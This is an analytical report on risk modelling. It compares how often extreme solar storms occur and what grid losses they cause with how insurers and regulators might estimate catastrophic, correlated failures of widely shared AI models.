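| Riley (2012) | Power law | 12% | None reported | 78 years |
| Love (2012) | Count of one storm | 6.3% | 0–23% | 153 years |
| Love and colleagues (2015) | Lognormal | 10.7% | 4.1–21.4% | 88 years |
| Open Philanthropy | Generalized Pareto | 0.33% | 0–4.0% | About 3,000 years |
| Riley and Love (2017) | Power law | 10.3% | 0.9–18.7% | 92 years |
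| Riley and Love (2017) | Lognormal | 3.0% | 0.6–9.0% | 328 years |
| Moriña and colleagues (2019) | Clustered waiting times | 0.92% | 0.46–1.87% | About 1,080 years |
| *Using the aa index over the last 14 solar cycles* | Longer record | 6.8% | None reported | 143 years |

These differences directly affect an insurance premium. If the storm would cost an insurer 10 billion dollars, the expected cost is about 128 million dollars a year using Riley's 2012 estimate and about 9 million using the estimate from Moriña and colleagues. The shape of the tail explains only part of the gap, because the two lognormal fits in the table also differ by a factor of more than three.

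The intervals are also too narrow, because each is calculated as if its method were correct. In 2015, Love and colleagues estimated the 100-year storm at 880 nT. In 2019, Love fitted a lognormal curve with an upper limit and got 542 nT, which would make the 1989 storm rarer than once a century. Love (2021), in *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities*, ranked storms from eleven solar cycles and found a 24.6 percent chance per cycle of exceeding the 1989 storm, or about once in 39 years.

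### Where the 150-year figure comes from

A return period of about 150 years, with a range of 70 to 600, is often linked to NERC. *Space Weather*, a chapter of the 2015 US national risk assessment, attributes it to a model that NERC cited. NERC's document credits the range to Love's analysis and concludes only that a storm like the one in 1859 is probably rarer than once in 100 years.

Love's formula for the range is short. If observers have seen $k$ events in $\tau$ years, the yearly rate lies between

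$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\sqrt{k} - \frac{z}{2}\right)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\sqrt{k} + \frac{z}{2}\right)^2$$

where $z = 1$ gives a 68 percent interval and $z = 2$ a 95 percent one. With one storm in 153 years, $z = 1$ gives 1 in 612 to 1 in 68, which is the familiar range after rounding. The "150 years" is simply the time from 1859 to the year of Love's paper. At $z = 2$ the rate could be anything from zero to 1 in 38.

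The range of 70 to 600 years therefore leaves out almost a third of the probability. It is easy to mistake for the full uncertainty because the slides for Love's talk, *Uncertainties in estimates of the occurrence rate of rare space weather events*, label it as 95 percent. The risk assessment's notes give a wider range of 51 to 3,000 years. According to the notes, the team kept the narrower range for consistency with NERC, and Lloyd's used the same model, so the similar figure from Lloyd's does not independently confirm the estimate.

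A count of one is also open to dispute. Hayakawa, Cliver and colleagues (2023), in *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February*, reconstructed a storm of at least 834 nT from old magnetic readings and sightings of auroras as far south as Bombay. They consider it comparable to the storms of 1859 and 1921. Three such storms in the 167 years to 2026 would mean one every 56 years. That rate is biased upward because the count starts in a year chosen for its storm. Leaving out the 1859 storm gives two in 167 years, or one every 84 years.

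This evidence is hard to reconcile with the lower estimates in the table. Moriña and colleagues assumed that no storm of that size had occurred since 1859. The waiting times they fitted imply about a 0.3 percent chance of a second such storm within 13 years and a third within the next 49.

The size of the 1859 storm is uncertain, and estimates depend heavily on readings that staff at one observatory in Bombay took by eye. In *On the uncertain intensity estimate of the 1859 Carrington storm*, Love and colleagues (2024) put the most likely Dst at 964 nT with the observatory's most extreme reading and 866 nT without it. Earlier researchers had estimated 1,760 nT. With that figure, Moriña and colleagues get a 0.0005 percent chance of such a storm per decade, instead of 0.92 percent.

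Analysts can therefore estimate the frequency of extreme solar storms only roughly. A planner could defend any return period from about 50 years to more than 1,000. The same difficulty affects smaller extrapolations, such as the 250-year storm that Oughton and colleagues derived from 39 years of data for their model of the US grid. But researchers have hundreds of lesser storms to fit a curve to, and at least one extreme storm to check it against.

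### What three quiet years can show about AI

There is no similar curve to fit for AI catastrophes. Suppose that businesses have used foundation models widely for three years, and that in this time no shared failure has caused losses on the scale of a natural catastrophe. If such failures occur at a constant yearly rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

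$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \lambda \approx \frac{3.0}{T}$$

For three years without a catastrophe, the bound is about 1.0 per year, which corresponds to a 63 percent chance of at least one in any year. This does not mean that a catastrophe is likely. Three years without one would be expected if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 per year, and would not be very surprising if it were 1 in 2. Lowering the bound to 1 in 200, the level that European insurers commonly look at, would take about 600 years without a catastrophe.

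Counting each AI model separately doesn't tighten the bound on how often a catastrophe happens across all models. Twenty widely used models over three years make 60 model-years, which lowers the bound to 1 catastrophe per 20 model-years. With twenty models in use, that again allows one catastrophe per year somewhere among them. The larger count tightens the bound only for a business that depends on a single model, and only if all twenty models are equally reliable.

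Laboratory tests avoid the long wait because a tester can run thousands of attempts in a day. If none of 3,000 attempts fails, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate per attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies more complex bounds for AI agents that do multi-step tasks, and treats its reanalysis of a published evaluation as conditional on the assumptions. To turn a rate per attempt into a rate per year, an analyst would need to know how often real users create the test conditions and how many businesses would have failures at once when they do.

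### A hazard that changes while analysts count

Conditions would also have to stay the same for those 600 years. Developers replace their models within months, and an old model's record of no catastrophes is weak evidence about its successor. If only the current model's record counted, and that model had been in use for six months, the bound would be 6 catastrophes per year instead of 1.

Growth in use makes the record even weaker evidence. Suppose use doubles every year and the chance of a catastrophe rises in proportion to use, because more requests mean more chances to hit a hidden flaw. If the first year counts as 1 unit of use, the three years of wide deployment so far total $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ units, less than the 8 units in the fourth year alone. The same calculation then puts the upper bound on next year's rate at $3.0 \times 8/7$, or about 3.4 catastrophes.

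The past is also a poor guide to attacks because attackers look for a new route when a company closes one, so a frequency measured before a new defense no longer applies after it. In its study of solar storms, the advocacy group Resilient Societies (2017) contrasts attackers, whom defenses and threats of retaliation may deter, with the Sun, which is "undeterrable." The group meant this as a warning about storms, but it also makes their frequency easier to estimate, because upgrading transformers doesn't change how often the Sun erupts.

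The Sun's activity changes, mostly over a cycle of about eleven years and sometimes over longer periods. Riley and Love warn that their forecasts may be upper limits if the Sun is entering a quieter period. But these changes take years or decades, and astronomers can track them by counting sunspots. It is uncertain whether the rate of AI failures will even rise or fall, because developers repair flaws after incidents, which lowers the rate, while new capabilities and new uses may raise it.

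### Counting near misses

One reply is that analysts need not wait for catastrophes, because smaller failures show how close the system has come to one. Nuclear regulators have worked this way for decades. When a pump fails or a plant loses outside power, engineers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculate the chance that further failures would have led to core damage. If $q_j$ is that chance for incident $j$, and the incidents occurred over $T$ years, the estimated yearly rate of the accident is

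$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_j q_j$$

Many AI incidents are available for such a calculation. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 severe incidents in services that run large language models into four categories: failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. Separate reviewers agreed closely on the labels, so such incidents can be counted consistently.

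The hard part is estimating $q_j$, the chance that an outage grows into a catastrophe. With 20 serious outages a year, a chance of 1 in 1,000 gives an estimate of one catastrophe every 50 years, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 gives one every 500. Nuclear engineers can calculate this chance from a plant's design because they know which barriers remain and have failure records for the parts. An outside analyst seldom knows what backup an AI provider has, or what its customers' customers would do without the service.

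Treating outages like storms, by fitting a curve to their lengths and extending it to outages of a week or more, assumes that long outages come from the same processes as short ones. Open Philanthropy describes the same problem with solar eruptions, where clouds in different speed ranges may have different physical origins, so a curve fitted to the slower ones may not apply to the fastest. The frequency of two-hour outages from bad configuration files may be of very little help in estimating how often a court order takes a model off the market. Near misses are least useful for correlated errors, which may leave no incident record.

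Tests of AI models can reveal near misses too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) measured the probability that each query would produce a specified bad output, even when the model had answered safely. They transformed the ten highest probabilities using extreme value theory, fitted a straight line to the results, and extended it to far larger numbers of queries. In one set of tests, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time.

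This is the closest AI has to the storm method, with the advantage that the researchers could generate the larger set of queries and check their forecasts. They also found that the choice of tail matters. Their method's forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a lognormal fit. But the forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's refusals. The method also forecasts only a specific behavior in one model, and estimating the yearly rate of a failure that stops many businesses would take several more steps.

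*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets an upper bound on the chance that an AI system's next output will contain a new kind of failure, without requiring testers to name the possible failures in advance. Testers can check the bound after each output without invalidating it. On synthetic data, the bound held about as often as it should. It could help a developer decide when to stop testing, but it counts any new kind of failure, including small or isolated ones.

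### Expert judgment and scenarios

When there are too few records, analysts can ask experts. In structured expert judgment, each expert gives best guesses and ranges, and also answers test questions whose answers the organizers know. Experts get more weight in the combined estimate if their ranges contain the right answers about as often as they should without being too wide to be useful. For AI, the test questions would have to be about ordinary events, such as the number of outages next quarter, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. Solar experts have decades of measurements and still disagree by a factor of more than thirty, so close agreement among experts about AI would be a reason for suspicion.

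The record so far, three years without an event, would also do little to correct a mistaken expert. Suppose an expert initially expected a rate of 1 in 50 per year and weighted that guess as if it came from observing one event in 50 years. Under a standard updating rule, the expert would now expect 1 in 53. An expert who began at 1 per year, with the weight of one event in one year, would now expect 1 in 4. Because the record lowers very high estimates but barely changes low ones, an insurer's price would rest mostly on the experts' starting opinions. A combined judgment is still better than an unstated guess, because others can see the range of opinions and challenge it.

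The last reply is to leave out probability. Analysts describe an event, assume that it happens and work out the loss. Insurers already do this. *Extreme space weather*, a Lloyd's report, says that the firms running Lloyd's syndicates must carry out Realistic Disaster Scenario exercises using scenarios that Lloyd's publishes. For AI, a scenario might be the loss of one widely used model for three days. Neither the 600 years nor the changing hazard prevents that calculation, but the calculation cannot produce an exceedance curve or a premium.

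Choosing how severe a scenario should be still tends to require an estimate of probability. NERC could justify its benchmark field as a cautious estimate of a 1-in-100-year event and compare it with the 1-in-50-year ice and wind loads for which utilities already design their lines. Analysts have no comparable reference for choosing between a three-day AI outage and a three-week one. They can run both and see at what length the losses become unmanageable, but deciding whether to pay for protection against the longer outage still means judging how likely it is.

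## What is exposed and how likely each part is to fail

To simulate a storm or outage, analysts need a list of what it could reach and the probability that each item fails. Oughton and colleagues produced both for the US power grid, mostly from public data. Their loss estimate needed many details, and they had to assume a lot of them even though the grid appears on public maps. There is no comparable public map of which businesses depend on which AI models.

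### From magnetic records to currents

The researchers used magnetic readings from 1985 to 2024 to pick out the storms in which Dst fell below −140 nT or Kp exceeded 8. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the model to a single state, puts the number of these storms at 92. Magnetic observatories are far apart, so the researchers estimated the magnetic field between them. They then calculated the electric field at about 1,700 sites in each storm, using survey measurements of how the ground at each site responds to a changing magnetic field. For each site, they fitted a lognormal distribution to the storm peaks and extrapolated it to the 100-year value and beyond.

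Their simulated 100-year storm applies the 100-year value at every site at once. Verma and colleagues point out that scenarios built this way do not represent any single storm. A real storm that reached the 100-year value for Minnesota would probably fall short of the one for Georgia, so a storm that reached it at every site would be rarer than once a century. The estimated losses may therefore be too high for a 100-year storm.

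The researchers took substation locations from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, and power line routes from a federal dataset. They connected a line to a substation wherever it passed within 250 meters. The voltage along a line is the electric field added up along its route. The current is that voltage divided by the resistance of the whole circuit, which runs through the line, the transformers at both ends and the ground. For example, a 100-kilometer line that lies along a field of 2 volts per kilometer has 200 volts along it, so if the circuit's resistance is 4 ohms, the current is 50 amperes. But the researchers calculated the currents for the whole network together, because currents from several lines meet at each substation.

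Utilities do not publish the design of each transformer, partly for security reasons, so the researchers inferred the likely type from the voltages of the connected lines. They then ran 2,000 simulations that varied the number of transformers at a substation, their winding design and the resistance of their connection to the ground.

### How a current becomes a probability of failure

A fragility curve turns each current into a chance of failure. Let $I$ be the current in each phase of a transformer (large ones have three phases), $m$ the current at which half of such transformers fail, and $b$ the spread between weak ones and strong ones. Then

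$$P(\text{fail} \mid I) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(I/m)}{b}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below $z$. The formula follows if every transformer has its own breaking point and the logarithms of the breaking points form a bell curve. With $m = 100$ amperes and $b = 0.5$, the chance of failure is 8 percent at 50 amperes, 50 percent at 100 and 92 percent at 200.

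Oughton and colleagues set $m$ at 75 amperes and drew $b$ at random between 0.25 and 0.50. The choice of $b$ hardly matters near 75 amperes, but at 37.5 amperes the chance of failure is 0.3 percent with the smallest $b$ and 8 percent with the largest. They also lowered $m$ by up to 40 percent for old transformers. With $b = 0.5$, the full reduction raises the chance of failure at 50 amperes from 21 to 58 percent.

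The 75-ampere figure comes from a NERC standard, which requires utilities to assess a transformer for overheating if the benchmark storm would drive at least that much current through it. Verma and colleagues, who kept the figure, stress that it is a threshold for assessment, not an observed failure point. A regulator would normally set such a threshold well below the current at which half the equipment breaks, so the curve may overstate heat damage. But Oughton and colleagues also count a failure when protective equipment wrongly disconnects a healthy transformer, which can happen at lower currents. Neither team fitted the curve to records of failed transformers, so it is an informed assumption.

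### From failed substations to a daily loss

In each run, every substation fails independently with the probability given by the curve. Everyone whose nearest substation has failed then counts as without power, although a town's power does not always come from the nearest one. The daily loss is the output of those areas plus the losses of suppliers elsewhere.

The loss estimates differ between versions. The first preprint, from December 2024, used fixed heat limits for transformers instead of a curve and put the loss at 6 billion to more than 10 billion dollars a day. A revised preprint of June 2026 gave much lower figures. Verma and colleagues and Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, report still lower figures from the version in the journal *AGU Advances*.

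| Version | Loss per day, 100-year storm | Loss per day, 250-year storm | People without power, 250-year storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised preprint (June 2026) | $1.45 billion (1.30–1.60) | $2.04 billion (1.86–2.22) | 5.7 million |
| *AGU Advances* (2026) | $1.22 billion | $1.81 billion (1.65–1.96) | 5.1 million |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals, and for the 250-year storm each version's estimate lies outside the other's interval. The intervals cover only the inputs that the simulation varied. Oughton and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals leave out uncertainty about the storm itself and about the future grid.

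Besides voltage collapse and cascading failures, the model leaves out the time needed to restore power. Including it could raise the total enormously, because a tripped transformer may return within hours while a destroyed one can take more than a year to replace. The model also leaves out two factors that would lower the total. Operators can switch lines to steer current away from weak transformers, and hospitals and data centers have backup power. The researchers think the omissions that make the estimate too low outweigh those that make it too high, and they describe their results as generally a lower bound.

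### What the May 2024 storm could test

The researchers compared their simulated currents for the G5 storm of May 2024 with measurements from monitors on some transformers at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility. The correlation between simulated and measured current, ignoring its sign, ranged from 0.02 at one site to 0.70 at another. At the worst site, the squared errors were almost 17 times as large as they would have been from guessing the average current throughout. When the researchers averaged sites over squares 200 kilometers wide, the correlation with measurements was 0.42.

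The simulation was more accurate for slow changes, over periods longer than about four minutes, and underestimated short peaks. Brief peaks matter less because a transformer takes time to heat up, but the error still matters, so the model is more useful for identifying which regions are in danger than for predicting which transformer will fail.

For some purposes, a simpler method may do nearly as well as a full simulation. *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (Wilkerson, 2025) found that a linear formula could estimate the largest current at a site from two NERC scaling factors, one for latitude and one for the local ground. Oughton and colleagues used similar formulas to predict regional averages, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with their full simulation. A planner who only needs to rank regions could start with a few good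 predictors.

All these comparisons test the step from magnetic field to current. Because the storm caused no catastrophic damage to the grid, they do not test the step from current to failure, where the model relies most on assumption. The best-developed loss model for solar storms therefore has a detailed map, a partly tested hazard component and an untested fragility curve. An AI version should be held to the same standard.

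### Who relies on which AI model

In an AI loss model, the unit that fails should be a business process, such as approving loans or sorting patients' messages. A whole firm is too coarse, because the same bank may use AI to draft emails and to screen payments, and only the emails can wait. The loss model should also record which AI model each process depends on, often through another company's product.

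In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) proposes that financial firms list the AI used in each of their services. The list would cover AI the firm developed itself, AI inside products it bought, and models it uses directly from a developer. Shelby says firms' existing lists are frequently incomplete because AI often arrives in a vendor's product or a team adds it to a workflow without recording it.

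The trouble is that no single company can see the whole chain. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if process $i$ uses product $j$ and 0 if it does not, and let $B_{jk}$ be 1 if product $j$ calls model $k$. The number of routes from process $i$ to model $k$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij} B_{jk}$$

and the process is exposed if there is at least one. A bank knows which products its processes use, and each vendor knows which models its product calls, but the sum requires both. Suppose a bank has ten critical processes. Two call a certain model under the bank's own contract, and five others use vendors' products, three of which run on that same model. The bank's contracts show two exposed processes when there are really five.

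The map also has to cover more than the area of interest. To estimate losses for Virginia, Verma and colleagues modeled eleven other states and the District of Columbia as well, because the current in a Virginian transformer depends on lines elsewhere. A map of British banks' exposure to AI would similarly have to include foreign software companies.

Where no map exists, an analyst could assign processes to AI models by market share, much as Oughton and colleagues assigned people to the nearest substation. This can badly misjudge the extremes even when it gets the average right. If 50 hospitals in a region each chose their supplier independently, the failure of an AI model with a fifth of the market would affect about ten of them, and the chance of it affecting more than half would be practically zero. But if all 50 bought the same records software, and its vendor had a one-in-five chance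 of having chosen that model, the failure would affect all 50 or none. The expected number is ten in both cases, so an analyst needs a map of actual purchases to know which one applies.

The existing evidence is mostly about how widely businesses use AI. Shelby cites a survey published in November 2024 by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which found that about three quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI and that foundation models accounted for roughly a sixth of the uses. Figures like these show the scale of use, but not which processes would stop if a particular model failed.

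*International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that reliance on a few general-purpose models could make finance, healthcare and other critical sectors vulnerable to a fault in one model. It adds that analysts have no reliable way to predict how failures would spread through connected systems. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), identifies a need for better access to data on how people use AI. It also says that cloud providers, model developers and the platforms that host models share limited information with one another, though each knows about a different part of the chain.

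Even a complete map of which processes depend on which AI models would go out of date quickly. A substation stays where it is for decades, while a software vendor can move its product to another model in an afternoon without telling its customers. Some products send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, so the same process may depend on different models from one minute to the next. The map would need a date on every link and, for products that switch between models, the share of requests going to each.

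### What financial regulators already record

Finance is the sector closest to having such a map. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts for technology services. For services that support critical functions, firms must also list important subcontractors and assess how hard the supplier would be to replace. Supervisors collect the registers, so they can see where many firms depend on the same supplier, which no individual bank can see. They also use the data to decide which suppliers need direct oversight. Escode's *The UK Critical Third Party (CTP) Regime* notes that the EU has published its first list of these suppliers.

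In the UK, a 2023 law allows the Treasury to designate a supplier as a critical third party, which brings it under the oversight of financial regulators. HM Treasury (2024) traces this regime to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which began monitoring cloud providers in 2018 and concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few of them could threaten financial stability. The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) identifies the companies as units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

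None of the four mainly develops AI models, although all offer access to models through their clouds. A parliamentary committee had recommended in January that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026), the committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government may need to add specific AI firms as financial companies use more AI.

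The EU registers are more useful for a loss model than the UK designations because they connect suppliers to the functions that depend on them. But they describe contracts and companies, and an AI failure may affect only one version of one model. A bank that reaches an AI model through its cloud contract may record only the cloud provider. An analyst could then use the bank's entry to simulate an outage at the provider but not a faulty update to the model. Supervisors could narrow this gap by adding two fields to the register, for the AI model behind each service and for whether the supplier may change it without notice. These financial rules do not cover hospitals, shippers or retailers.

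Outages reveal some of the missing dependencies. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the cloud outage of October 2025, which affected numerous financial firms and showed how heavily UK finance depends on a few providers. A firm that didn't know its payroll software ran on Amazon's cloud would have learned it that day. An analyst who recorded which services failed in each outage could gradually map these dependencies. The map would omit firms whose backups worked, and any dependence on an AI model that kept running but gave wrong answers.

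### What to put on the horizontal axis

A fragility curve for AI needs a variable to replace current. For outages, the obvious candidate is the number of hours the service is down. UK rules already require banks and insurers to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the maximum tolerable disruption to it. An analyst could use this tolerance as $m$. If a process has a tolerance of 8 hours and $b$ is 1, the formula gives an 8 percent chance of failure in a 2-hour outage, 50 percent in an 8-hour one and 92 percent in a 32-hour one.

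Using tolerances in this way would have the same weakness as using the 75-ampere figure, because a number chosen for a rulebook would again replace a measured breaking point. A bank that sets its tolerance at 8 hours has stated how long a disruption it could accept, but it may be able to cope for only 3 hours, or for as long as 30. Tolerances are still a reasonable starting point, because firms must also test whether they can stay within them.

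Wrong answers are harder to measure than downtime. Shelby uses the term "silent degradation" for cases where an AI keeps responding on time and in the right format while its answers get worse. One of Shelby's examples is a lender whose AI model scores every application promptly but becomes steadily less accurate as the lender moves into a new group of customers. The lender would never exceed a tolerance set in hours of downtime, because the service stays up. Shelby therefore proposes adding a tolerance for errors, so that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a system must become to count as having failed.

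The error rate on a firm's own requests could then serve as the axis. Suppose that an update makes a model misread dates that put the day before the month. A British hospital might find errors in 5 percent of its records and an American retailer in none, so the intensity would be 5 percent at the hospital and zero at the retailer, even though both use the same faulty model. The strength of a solar storm also varies from place to place, but researchers can calculate it for any substation from measurements of the ground and the magnetic field. For a software flaw, an analyst would have to run a sample of each customer's past requests through the faulty and correct versions and count the differences.

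A developer could do this for its direct customers once it knew about a flaw. It could also do it for a hypothetical flaw, so error rates can be used in scenarios. But nobody can measure the intensity of a flaw that no one has found or imagined. Storms are different, because the fields in a storm larger than any on record would still be measured in volts per kilometer.

Analysts may not need a curve for security holes, because a server either runs the vulnerable version or doesn't. If it does, they need one probability that attackers will reach it and succeed, which depends on how quickly the owner installs fixes and how attractive the target is.

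Analysts could also grade AI failures by their consequences, such as the number of businesses affected, but this would make prediction partly circular. If they call a failure severe because many businesses stopped, its severity cannot explain why those businesses stopped. The Mercalli scale, which earthquake engineers used for decades, has the same problem because it grades shaking by what people felt and how badly buildings cracked. Error rates and hours of outage avoid this problem because analysts can measure both before adding up the damage.

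Analysts could therefore map which units are exposed to outages and how likely each is to fail, at least in finance, where much of the map exists and the axis is simple. For faulty updates, they could do this only with the developers' cooperation. For undiscovered flaws, they can work only with invented examples.

### What makes a process fragile

In the grid model, a transformer's chance of failure depends on its age and design as well as on the current. Similarly, the chance that a business process using AI fails could depend on how much the AI does without supervision, whether people can take over, whether the firm controls when its model changes, and whether another model is ready. The effects of these factors differ by type of failure.

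| Feature | Outage | Faulty update | Flaw present since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts without review | Work stops unless staff can step in | Errors reach customers unchecked | Errors reach customers unchecked |
| Practiced manual fallback | Keeps the process going | Helps once someone notices | Helps once someone notices |
| Fixed model version | No protection | Protects until the developer retires the version | No protection, and may delay the repair |
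| Substitute model | Helps if it has spare capacity | Helps once someone notices | Helps only if the substitute lacks the flaw |

Autonomy affects how many errors get through and how long they continue. If a faulty update makes 2 percent of a lender's 5,000 daily decisions wrong and nobody checks them, 100 wrong decisions reach customers each day. If staff review every decision and catch 80 percent of the errors, only 20 reach customers, and the staff will probably report the problem sooner. In the UK survey that Shelby cites, most uses of AI in finance involved some automated decision-making, but few were fully autonomous. Whether a process is labelled autonomous is a weak predictor of how many errors get through, because a reviewer who has approved thousands of correct answers in a row may stop reading them closely, which leaves the process effectively unchecked.

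Shelby sorts AI dependencies into three classes. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider in acceptable time, degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form without the AI, and irreducible if the service would stop. A customer-service assistant is degradable as long as the firm keeps a call center large enough to take over. If the firm then shrinks the call center, the dependency moves toward irreducible, even though the AI hasn't changed. The same happens when a bank starts using an AI model to spot suspicious payments and shuts down its old rule-based system.

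Shelby calls a fallback fictional if it exists only on paper, and a questionnaire would probably not detect one. An insurer that asks "Do you have a manual fallback?" will get the same "yes" from a firm that practices every quarter and from one that wrote a plan three years ago. Asking when the firm last held an exercise, and what share of normal work the staff completed during it, would distinguish the two. The answers would also give the insurer a number to use in a fragility curve.

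Some developers let customers keep using a fixed version of a model, a practice called version pinning. Pinning protects a process from a faulty update for as long as the old version remains available. It does not help in an outage, and it can prolong the harm from a flaw present since release, because the repair comes in a newer version that the customer has chosen not to use. If half of a developer's customers are on older versions, a bad update affects only the other half on the first day. But when the developer retires an old version, its remaining users may all have to move in the same week. Shelby warns that a model reached through an outside provider may change without notice, leaving the customer no control over the timing.

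A substitute model is the most obvious protection against an outage, but the firm has to test it in advance because instructions written for one model may produce different results on another. Shelby recommends placing a layer of software between the firm's systems and the model, so that the firm can swap providers without rebuilding everything, and avoiding features that only one provider offers. Swapping does not help when both providers are down, as they were on September 3, 2026, and a silent failure does not trigger a swap.

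Shelby's scheme is qualitative, and turning it into probabilities would require data on which processes failed and which did not. For short outages, those data are easier to get than for transformers, because AI services go down every month, while large storms are rare and nobody would overload hundreds of transformers as a test. Suppose that after a 3-hour outage an insurer asks about 200 processes that relied on the service and finds that 30 of them stopped. The estimated chance of failure at 3 hours is then 15 percent, give or take 5 percentage points if the processes are a fair sample and failed independently. Data from a few outages of different lengths would trace the lower part of a fragility curve, and with enough processes the insurer could see whether practiced fallbacks and tested substitutes made a difference.

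The curve would be least certain for outages of days or weeks, which matter most in a catastrophe. Firms can extend the curve by switching off the AI for a day as a drill and recording what stops. They can also slip known errors into the AI's output and count how many the staff catch. This measures the catch rate only for errors the testers thought of, and a real flaw may produce mistakes that look far more plausible.

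## How strongly the failures of AI systems move together

A fragility curve covers one unit at a time, so a loss model also has to describe how failures move together.

In a solar storm model, physics supplies most of that description. Suppose a storm has a 1 percent chance of striking in any year, that it gives each of two substations a 20 percent chance of failing, and that neither fails otherwise. Once the storm has struck, the model can treat the two failures as independent, as Oughton and colleagues did for the US grid. Over many years the failures are still correlated, at about 0.2 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the two always fail together. The modeler can calculate this correlation from the storm's frequency and the fragility curve, without estimating it separately.

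The same reasoning works for AI systems that depend on one shared model, as long as analysts know which systems depend on it. It doesn't work for separately built systems. No law of physics determines which mistakes two companies' models have in common, so researchers have to measure the overlap.

### The part that averaging cannot remove

Suppose that $N$ AI systems estimate the same quantity. Each system's error has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two systems have correlation $r$. The variance of their average adds up $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, each equal to $r s^2$, and divides the total by $N^2$:

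$$\frac{N s^2 + N(N-1)\, r s^2}{N^2} = \frac{(1-r)\,s^2}{N} + r s^2$$

The first term shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows, while the second does not depend on $N$. This is because each error can be split into a part common to all the systems and a part specific to each system. The specific parts are positive in some systems and negative in others, so they cancel in the average, which leaves the common part at its full size.

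If the correlation $r$ between systems is 0.5, the average of two systems has 75 percent of the variance of one, and the average of ten has 55 percent. Adding more systems never brings this below 50 percent, the level for two independent systems. In general, averaging any number of systems with correlation $r$ reduces variance by no more than averaging $1/r$ independent ones.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, proves a similar result for losses. If many AI agents share a foundation model, the average loss in the worst cases has a floor that adding more agents does not lower. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting their model to real data as an open problem. The floor's height depends on $r$, which has to come from experiments.

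### AI models as traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated the floor for language models acting as traders. Seven models each decided how much to buy or sell in 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then correlated the remainders across all 21 pairs of models. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, with a floor of 0.010 for the average of many. The implied correlation is nearly 0.5, so by the formula, averaging an unlimited number of these models would reduce the variance about as much as averaging two independent traders.

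The correlation was higher for more capable models, as measured by general tests unrelated to trading. Having the same provider did not predict how correlated two models were. The researchers conclude that using more providers would not address the main cause of correlated behavior.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could shift more than a quarter of the data, and an ordinary significance test will overstate the certainty of the trend. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but 21 pairs cover only seven. Whichever seven were used, only three pairs come from the same company, too few to rule out a moderate provider effect. Most of the models are also small and cheap, so the trend may not extend to the strongest ones. The remainder is not necessarily error, because two traders might both sell for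 a sensible reason, such as a limit on how much they may hold.

A second experiment simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every AI trader received the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high, the pricing error rose with the share of AI traders. When AI traders made up the whole market, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

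This shows how a shared source of false information can make a helpful similarity harmful. But the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how well they follow instructions. Each simulated market contained only one AI model, so the experiment could not show whether mixing models from several companies would have reduced the error. Real markets also have people and institutions that can stop trading or bet against an obvious mistake.

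### Mistakes shared by separately built models

Economists and computer scientists worried about shared algorithms before language models became common. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, considered two firms that hire one person each from the same pool. If both use the same ranking, the second firm to hire gets that ranking's second choice, whereas a separate ranking would give it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates. They proved that both firms can be worse off sharing an algorithm, even when it is more accurate than either firm's own judgment and there is no unexpected shock. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Both results concern the average quality of decisions, so they don't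 show how bad the worst years could be, which is what a catastrophe model estimates.

Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems that share components tend to reject the same people. Systems that shared training data reliably did. The results for systems that shared a foundation model were mixed, because they depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model to each task. A map showing that two products use the same model is therefore not enough to predict how similar their errors will be.

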